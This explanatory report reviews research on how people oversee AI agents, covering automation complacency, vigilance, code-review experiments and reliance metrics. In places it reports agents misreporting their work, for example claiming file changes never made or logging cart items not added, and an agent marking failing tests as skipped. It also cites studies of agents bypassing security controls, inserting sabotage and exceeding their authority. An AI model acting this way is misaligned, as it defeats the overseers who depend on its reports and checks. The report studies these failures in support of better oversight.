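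Users could have prevented some data exposures without any programming. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible apps and other files containing sensitive corporate data, all made with AI coding tools. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. According to eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*, Replit, one of the companies involved, replied that users can change it with a single click. The check is easy for anyone who knows the setting exists, but knowing what to check is part of the skill that an inexperienced builder lacks.

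### When the agent reports on its own work

A user who can't inspect an agent's work often relies on the agent's own summary as the main evidence of what it did. Mittal and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose agent reported changing 15 files but had left one of them untouched. Reports of actions an agent never took made up 10.3% of the failures they collected.

An agent's report of success is informative only if the agent rarely reports success after failing. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks correctly and reports success every time it does. If it also reports success after 80% of its failures, a success report raises the probability that the work is correct only from 90% to 92%. If it reported success after 10% of its failures, the probability would rise to 99%.

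Users may also credit an agent with checks it never made. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) reports that people in 500 AI-assisted programming sessions routinely assumed the model could verify whether its code was usable, and so skipped their own checks. Many agents can now run the code they write, but a user still can't infer from a confident summary that the agent did so.

The false reports come from a wider study by Mittal and colleagues, who used a language model to find 4,367 posts describing failures among 163,487 Reddit posts. They sorted the failures into 23 types, a taxonomy they call MANDATE. They then had 73 experienced users each read about five of the types and rate how serious each would be and how easy it would be to notice. Users expected the more serious types to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Users gave the highest severity ratings, just over 4 out of 5, to agents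 that bypassed security controls or exposed private information.

The correlation reflects users' expectations, since nobody measured whether they would notice these failures. In nearly half of the 365 ratings, the user had never experienced the failure they were rating. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because unfamiliar failures seem more serious and harder to notice.

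The posts came from only eight communities, mostly about coding or running language models, and two of these supplied more than half. People tend to post about failures that are unusual or annoying, and they can't post about failures they never noticed, so hidden failures are probably the most underrepresented. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

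### People who could check but don't

The shop owner can't check an app's security, but other users accept answers without checking them even when checking would be easy. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this using short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so anyone who adds up the prices can see the mistake.

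In one experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer on others. People with access to it consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access solved 71% correctly where the chatbot was set to be right and 32% where it was set to be wrong. They also reported higher confidence, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

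Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happens. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who accepted a wrong answer might have given the same one unaided. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence, and implies that a faulty chatbot led people to miss roughly three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

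In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants without pay or feedback. Because the researchers introduced both at once, it is unclear which mattered more. Pay and feedback together can evidently reduce careless acceptance, but Virk and Liu's participants still missed serious flaws despite warnings and a bonus.

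Users of agents may have less reason to check answers than these participants, whose chatbot was wrong about half the time. If a wrong answer harms users only months later, or harms someone else, those who could check it may accept it unchecked, much like users who can't check.

### Tests, AI reviewers and experts

A user who can't check the work can try to have it checked another way. Automated tests are the easiest option, but they cover only what someone thought to test. The shop owner's app could pass every test of its booking system while leaving the customer list open to strangers. In Ma's study, the model's accuracy score was an automated check, and it made the faulty work look better.

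Tests are even less reliable when the agent can change them. One Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them would prevent that, though someone still has to choose the right tests.

A second AI can review work that no test covers. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of jobs and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Then 2% of jobs would contain an uncaught error. But if half of the errors are of a kind that both models miss, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest, 6% of jobs would contain an uncaught error.

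Two participants in Ma's study tried something similar. One had agents criticize each other's work, and the other asked the agent to compare the result with the requirements. Neither found the label leakage. An AI reviewer can also have a good overall record and still be poor at finding the error that matters most. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help grade the submissions, and human experts corrected 15 of its 160 scores, or less than 10%. Most of those corrections were on the item that covered label leakage, so the model got at least eight of its 20 scores on that item wrong.

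AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Deng and colleagues ran four AI security audits on each app and found 2,125 possible vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. Further checks by AI and by people confirmed 56% of them. A shop owner who received the unfiltered list couldn't tell which warnings to act on. The study also can't show how many flaws all four audits missed.

In part of the filtering, an AI tried to demonstrate each flaw with a harmless probe of the live app. Such demonstrations could make reviews more useful to people without the relevant skill. Most people can understand what it means when a stranger opens the customer list, even if they can't read the code behind it. A failed demonstration is much weaker evidence, because an attacker may find a method the reviewer didn't try.

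Hiring an expert to review the work can cost far less than hiring one to do it. Suppose the shop owner pays $1,000 for a security review that catches 80% of flawed apps, and each repair costs another $1,000. If the agent's app has an 80% chance of being sound, the owner loses an average of $1,000 without the review and gains an average of $1,840 with it. If that chance is 95%, the owner gains slightly less with the review than without it.

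The review's effectiveness depends on what the expert checks. An expert who checks ten of a report's 40 sources at random has a 75% chance of missing a single false citation. If there are four false citations, the chance of missing all of them is 30%. Checking the riskiest parts first, such as access to an app's customer records, should work better than random sampling. The expert also has to compare claims with the evidence behind them. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma's participants reviewed an analysis that reported correlations close to zero but discussed them as negative. None of the 20 participants, including the experts, caught the error.

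None of these methods can establish in advance whether the tax authorities will accept a deduction. Tests can confirm the arithmetic, and an accountant can estimate the chance of acceptance. Based on that estimate, the user can set aside enough money to repay the tax or decide not to claim the deduction.

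## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

People who can check an automated system often stop once it has worked well for a while. Psychologists took up the problem during the Second World War, when British radar operators missed signs of submarines after about half an hour at the screen. Later researchers studied pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial plant operators, and distinguished three kinds of lapse.

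Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. After half an hour of watching a calm pool, a lifeguard may miss a swimmer in trouble, even with nothing else to do. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, typically because it has been working well and other tasks compete for attention. A pilot busy on the radio may skip checking the altimeter because the autopilot has always held its altitude. Automation bias means following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because of a fire warning without checking the engine's temperature.

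### Losing concentration

Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, was the first systematic study of vigilance. Participants sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then between 26% and 28% in each of the remaining three.

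Mackworth could prevent the decline by alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests, or by telling participants each time whether they had caught or missed a signal. Rest is easy to arrange outside the laboratory, but this feedback isn't, because someone has to notice a failure before they can tell the watcher about it.

Ben Sharpe, a psychologist at the University of Chichester, found that experienced lifeguards did better than novices overall, but that lifeguards' detection declined significantly after 10 to 30 minutes regardless of experience.

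Psychologists disagree about why people stop watching. One theory is that a monotonous task lets the mind wander. Grier and colleagues (2003) argue instead that watching is hard work and uses up a limited capacity for attention. They cite studies in which people finished a watch more tired and restless, in a worse mood and with more headaches. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity shrinks when people have too little to do. These accounts suggest different remedies, such as breaks for people whose attention is depleted or more work for people who have too little. Reports of stress can't show which account is right, because boredom can be stressful too.

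Rare signals are also harder to catch, no matter how long someone has been watching. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search for tools among overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Making an automated system more reliable may therefore make its remaining failures harder to spot.

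### Looking elsewhere

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed that people can miss failures they would easily have seen if they had been looking. Twenty-four participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants also had to catch any faults the system missed.

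The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes. For some participants, the system always corrected 14 of them (87.5%), and for others it always corrected nine (56%). For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Average reliability was about 72% both for the two constant groups combined and for the variable group. Participants caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

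In a second experiment, participants who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. So the poor detection in the first experiment wasn't due to faults being too faint to see. The faults weren't rare either, since even the more reliable of the constant systems missed two every ten minutes. In the first experiment, participants had other work to do, and the automation's steady performance apparently gave them less reason to look away from that work.

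Real automation may fail only once in a long time. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) recreated this in half-hour sessions, with one failure in either the first or the last ten minutes. Some participants monitored a simple display, some the more complex engine gauges, and some the gauges while also doing other flight tasks. In the groups with the simple display and the full set of tasks, more people caught an early failure than a late one. Those who monitored only the gauges did equally well in both periods. This suggests that people get worse at catching failures over time mainly when they have too little or too much to attend to.

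People can get worse at monitoring a system as they become familiar with it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. People trusted more reliable systems more and monitored them less well, and their monitoring declined as they gained experience.

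### Following the machine

Even accurate instruments don't prevent automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated mission. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

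An omission error occurs when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a user assumes that an inbox is in order because an agent reported no problems. A commission error occurs when a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a user deletes a message because the agent wrongly labelled it junk.

Professionals act on false automated warnings and overlook problems that automation misses. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although its other indicators were normal. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman found that air traffic controllers were better at detecting a conflict between aircraft without an automated aid than with one that missed it.

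Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people distribute their attention. In their account, people come to trust a system that performs well and watch it less when they have other work. They then see few failures, partly because failures are rare and partly because they aren't looking, and this apparent success seems to justify watching even less. People sometimes look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows, so even eye-tracking records can overstate how much they have checked.

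Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and instructions to verify the system's output did not prevent automation bias. Similarly, Virk and Liu's participants missed flaws in an AI's analysis despite a highlighted warning. People can believe a warning and still not have enough attention left to act on it.

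### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her argument has four main premises:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. People keep the parts that designers could not, including the unusual cases, and must also watch for the system's failures.
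2. People keep their skills by using them, and automation takes over the routine work that provided the practice.
3. To take control, a person needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.
4. Even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for long.

So when the automation fails, someone who is out of practice and poorly informed must handle a harder problem than the ones they used to face every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

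An employer can weaken the second premise by providing practice in a simulator. The conclusion is also about how well people rescue a failing system, which is different from how often jobs end badly. Suppose people working by hand make mistakes in 5% of jobs and catch 80% of them, so 1% of jobs end badly. An automated system fails in 1% of jobs, and its out-of-practice supervisors catch only 40% of the failures, so 0.6% of jobs end badly. Fewer jobs end badly with automation, even though the supervisors are worse at catching failures. If the system failed in 2% of jobs, 1.2% would end badly, which is more than when people worked by hand.

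In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but they knew less about what was happening and performed worse when the automation failed. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more of the work and when it goes beyond gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The harm was most likely when systems went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. An AI agent that decides which messages to delete is making this kind of choice, so it falls in the riskier group.

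Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers to see what might apply to offices. It cautions that the research usually involves perception and movement tasks, often in emergencies, so the results may not carry over directly. Still, office workers seem to face some of the same difficulties. People who rely on an automated process can forget how it works, and this is partly why firms have found robotic process automation (software that repeats routine computer tasks) hard to maintain.

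### When looking less often is right

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that experiments such as the one from 1993 had not shown complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once. The best strategy is to look at each as often as its risk warrants, which may be rarely for a reliable system. A person who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss failures that happen between looks. To show complacency, researchers would have to state how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

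The best rate of checking can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a machine fills bottles automatically, and a worker who is busy elsewhere checks it every *T* hours. Each check costs *c* in lost time. The machine develops a fault λ times per hour on average, and an unnoticed fault wastes *D* worth of product per hour. Checking costs *c*/*T* per hour. A fault begins at a random moment between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 on average before the worker finds it. The average total cost per hour is therefore about

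*c*/*T* + λ*DT*/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives a best interval of

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*D*)

If each check costs $1 and a fault wastes $50 an hour, the results are:

| Average time between faults | Best interval between checks | Faults found within 30 minutes | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 38 minutes | 79% | $3.16 |
| 100 hours | 2 hours | 25% | $1.00 |
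| 1,000 hours | 6 hours 19 minutes | 8% | $0.32 |

As the machine becomes more reliable, a worker who follows the best checking schedule promptly finds a much smaller share of faults. An experimenter who recorded only that share would conclude that the worker had become complacent, even though the total cost has fallen by nine-tenths.

When faults become ten times rarer, the best interval between checks grows only about threefold. A worker who instead checks a tenth as often, every 6 hours 19 minutes rather than every 38 minutes, is complacent by this calculation and pays an average of $1.74 an hour, compared with $1.00 at the best interval. A worker who keeps checking every 38 minutes is too cautious and also pays $1.74. The best interval is shorter when faults are more expensive. If a fault wasted $5,000 an hour, the worker should check the same machine every 12 minutes.

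Greater reliability does not always justify monitoring automation less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best pattern of attention for a flight simulation with one automated task and found that it was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This could happen if, for example, the operator had to catch every fault within ten seconds, because the deadline would then determine how often to look. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had fallen short of the best pattern for at least part of the experiment. Moray and Inagaki asked for this kind of comparison with a stated standard, although the result depends on the penalties that the model assigns.

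The 1993 experiment is less conclusive. It recorded missed faults but not where people looked, and it did not specify how much neglecting the engine or the other tasks mattered. The difference in results between constant and variable reliability still needs explaining, because average reliability was the same. It may be reasonable to check a system more often when its reliability keeps changing, because its recent record is a poorer guide to how it will perform. The experiment therefore shows that steady reliability reduces monitoring, but not how much of the reduction was a mistake.

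Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, also worried that calling people complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The label is common in accident reports. According to Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, British rail investigators who reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 attributed 75% of them at least partly to complacency and over-familiarity. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, a team that had walked safely along the track while trains were running assumed it could do so again after lunch, although one safe walk was very weak evidence that the next would be safe. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, suggests investigators should ask whether people in such cases failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it, because the remedies differ.

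People can also intervene too much. Inagaki argues in a separate paper that people don't always trust machines too much, even smart ones. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people intervened more than necessary when the automation was far more capable than they were, because they felt they were contributing too little. In such cases, a campaign against complacency could make performance worse.

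### What kept people watching

People check automation more thoroughly when they have experienced its failures than when they have only been told about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to manage a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some students a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count the checks students skipped. Students who had experienced failures skipped fewer checks but still skipped some, and some students still followed a false diagnosis.

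This experiment partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because it compared people's checks with a stated standard. But that standard was complete verification, which may be more than a busy operator should do if the aid is nearly always right. The training made people check more, though whether they checked the right amount would depend on how serious an error would be.

Planting harmless test faults is a safer way to keep people watching than varying a system's reliability, the approach suggested by the 1993 results. Few operators would want an autopilot deliberately made to fail more often. Airport X-ray machines, for example, can insert fake images of weapons and then show screeners whether they caught them. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get the kind of feedback that kept the performance of Mackworth's participants from declining. The test faults have to resemble real ones,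 though, or people will learn to spot only the tests.

Handing the task back to the person for a while also helps. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a similar simulation for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engine. They caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. In two of the groups, people then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes: everyone in one group, and only those who had monitored poorly in the other. Both groups caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed, although the experiment followed them for only another 40 minutes.

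*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of simple connected units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduced the effects of constant reliability and of returning control to the operator. Because it did so without pride or laziness, complacency may come from ordinary learning, in which people who never need to respond to a gauge learn not to. Returning control can therefore help without shaming people into paying attention. It also restores some of the practice that Bainbridge said automation removes, though ten minutes of routine work will seldom include the rare emergency for which an operator most needs to prepare.

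## What happens to attention when people supervise an agent

Most people in these experiments watched displays that were always on, and they knew what a fault looked like. A programmer supervising an AI agent gives it a task, does something else for ten minutes and comes back to several hundred lines of code, with nothing to show which lines, if any, are wrong.

### Which older findings carry over

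The vigilance decrement is the older finding least likely to apply, because it comes from watching without a break, and few users watch an agent that way. Instead, they get work to review in bursts, which can be large. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a concentrating person reads 20 to 40. Unlike radar operators, who could not go back to a missed blip, users can at least read at their own pace, because the code stays on the screen until someone accepts it.

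Automation complacency should carry over to agents almost unchanged, since it requires only a system that has been working well and a person with other things to do. Automation bias probably carries over too, and may be harder to avoid. The students in the 1999 flight experiment could check the automated aid against gauges that were always right, but an agent's user often has to check the agent's work against the agent's own account of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who ordered food through an agent that operated a web browser. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the agent had added only two.

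An agent's errors are also harder to recognize than the engine faults in the 1993 experiments, which people detected easily once they had nothing else to do. A user can read a faulty line of code with full attention and still think it is correct, so reducing distractions won't necessarily help.

### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. They distinguish four kinds of oversight:

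- A priori control means setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of files it must never delete.
- Co-planning means working out the task with the agent, for example by revising its plan or breaking the job into smaller pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished work.

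The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it finished. They rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. Some found that an agent that had gone off track was easier to restart than to redirect. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers had given their agents small, quick tasks. That may be less true now, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025 and OpenAI's records suggest people have since begun giving agents much larger tasks.

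Thorough review is hard work, partly because each correction can change code the developer has already checked. One developer read and approved every line. Others judged the work by the agent's plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

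Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more output than anyone can inspect. Moray and Inagaki's argument about sampling partly supports this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners and found that scrutiny depended partly on the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, as it should. Scrutiny also depended on time pressure, which makes checking harder to fit in but doesn't make an error less harmful.

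Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers in Dhanorkar's study worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, so their habits may not be typical.

### What programmers missed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested what people do when an agent's code passes its checks but is wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two others, it had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

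Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. By design, half of the first versions that passed the checks were wrong.

In one task, the program had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Only one of the 12 people who were given this code fixed the defect.

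Overall, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of these failures came from making no effort to check:

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made general checks that did not target a particular risk | 23 |
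| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Participants' general checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to review its own code. These checks did not expose the defect, though they made participants look busy and perhaps feel careful.

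Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer time probably includes fixing it. When they found the defect, they also spent more of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish successes from failures. Keystroke counts would therefore be a poor measure of who was catching errors.

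Programmers with more skill in Python resolved more of their silent defects, but those with more experience of agents did no better than others. The six beginners resolved 17% (two of 12), the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. The skill groups are small, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

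Participants also improved after feedback. The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and after the first round the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of tasks), but were much more likely to recognize the defect in the second. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realizing that the experiment contained traps. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

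The 39% figure describes this experiment and doesn't estimate how many errors programmers catch at work. The researchers planted the defects, and participants resolved between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task, so other defects would have produced a different average. The tasks were also short, and little was at stake. At work, silent defects may be rarer, which would make them easier to miss, but programmers who have to maintain the code may check it more carefully. The experiment had no group working without an agent, so it doesn't show that participants would have written better code themselves.

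### After a visible failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that the effect fades quickly once the agent succeeds again. This would fit the older account of complacency.

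The evidence is thin, though. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the two groups received partly different tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that doesn't make up for the small sample. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the 50% afterwards is not clearly an improvement. Most of the contrast comes from the very poor results of the six.

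People may fail to scrutinize an agent's work even when they see a warning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

### When the agent explains its work

Unlike a dial, which shows only a reading, an agent usually supplies a plan, a record of its steps and a summary. These can help a user find an error or lead the user to think there isn't one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues investigated this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

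In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants saw the results of finished tasks with different kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary was used for different tasks.

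The researchers then built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the supporting evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, but the study was too small for that difference to mean much. They took about 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

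The green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence, since they appeared beside requirements that the agent's record described as met, even when the record was wrong. Similarly, a sensible plan is some evidence that the answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly. A user couldn't tell from the plan, for example, that the agent had estimated a ticket price.

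### Several agents at once

Developers often start a second agent because they are waiting for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents at once, usually two to four. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Some forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or found that it had been waiting for an answer. Developers could also miss an update in one of their windows if they looked away even briefly.

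Air traffic controllers and pilots also divide their attention, but their displays bring the important information together. ParallelPilot, a dashboard built by Long and colleagues, does something similar for coding agents. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, summarizes each agent's progress and signals when one needs attention. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for a similar set without it.

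With the dashboard, participants completed an average of 5.7 tasks, compared with 4.2 without it, and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. They rated their ability to notice when an agent had finished or needed help at 6.2 out of 7, up from 3.6 without the dashboard. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. One participant who preferred to work without the dashboard said that using it had meant "not thinking as hard."

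The experiment did not require anyone to review the code. The researchers checked that participants had made the changes they reported, but a task with a silent defect could still have counted as completed. The results therefore show that a dashboard can help people keep more agents busy, but not that people can supervise the extra work well.

Review time limits how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose each agent works alone for *W* minutes and each result then takes *R* minutes to review. Even with perfect timing, a person can keep no more than

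(*W* + *R*) / *R*

agents fully occupied. If an agent works for 20 minutes and a review takes five, the limit is five agents. If a careful review takes ten minutes, the limit is three. Someone who wants to keep five agents busy anyway has to halve the time spent on each review. Faster agents make the problem worse: with five minutes of work and ten minutes of review, one person can't keep even two agents busy.

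Evidence from longer periods is scarce. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial in which people struggled with the amount of information from three research agents running at once. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. Neither result shows how well people catch silent defects after weeks of good performance, when complacency should be strongest.

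### Does supervising agents erode skill?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents. A supervisor needs to know the task and to think critically about the agent's work. Delegating gives the supervisor less practice at both, so people may become worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may then train new models on these weaker supervisors' judgments.

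Research on agents offers some support for the claim that oversight depends on skill. Better programmers caught more silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. There is much less evidence that using agents erodes skill, and many of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite involve other kinds of AI. One reported lower brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model, but that is not a measure of lasting skill. "Cognitive surrender," another effect they mention, comes from Shaw and Nave's experiments with a chatbot. "Intuition rust" comes from research on cancer specialists who used AI at work. This effect is closer to the loss of an established skill, but using a clinical tool is different from handing an agent a whole task.

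The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite about agents comes largely from interviews and users' own reports. One important source, an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, shares an author, Passi, with the position paper. Developers in that study felt distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. This shows that the developer did not know that program, but not that they had become worse at programming, and studying the code might have solved the problem.

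People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents were better at completing their initial tasks but understood the code less well. This may have left them less prepared to supervise an agent later.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of agents were not detectably worse at finding defects, which is weak evidence against rapid skill loss. But a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate decline, and those who used agents most may have been better programmers to begin with. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed before the experiment said that their coding skills were "getting rusty."

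A direct test would measure how well programmers find defects without AI, before and after months of using agents, and compare them with programmers who kept writing code by hand. In the meantime, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate supervisors and help them keep their skills in the underlying work. The flight simulation in which people briefly took back the engine gauges gives this advice some support, though it measured attention, not skill.

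## Measuring whether reliance on an agent is appropriate

The number of errors a supervisor misses shows how well they checked an agent's work, but not whether they checked the right amount. Someone who catches every error by redoing all the work has gained nothing by delegating it. Judging whether reliance is appropriate therefore requires a standard. Researchers have developed one most fully for single decisions, in which a person answers a question, sees an AI's advice and answers again.

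### One decision at a time

Suppose a user chooses whether to keep or delete each of 100 messages, sees an AI's suggestion for each one, and then makes a final choice. The user's first choices are right 70 times, and the AI's suggestions are right 80 times.

| First answer | AI's advice | Messages | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 (user switched) | 11 (user did not switch) |
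| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 (user did not switch) | 4 (user switched) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Over-reliance is usually measured as the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Under-reliance is measured as the share of correct advice that the user rejects, which is 11 out of 80, or 14%. By these figures, the user is far too trusting.

But in eight of those 12 cases, the user had already given the same wrong answer without help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. They then calculate two ratios:

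- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice. Here it is 11/22, or 50%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer. Here it is 8/12, or 67%.

These ratios suggest the opposite problem, under-reliance, because the user ignored good advice half the time and gave in to bad advice only a third of the time.

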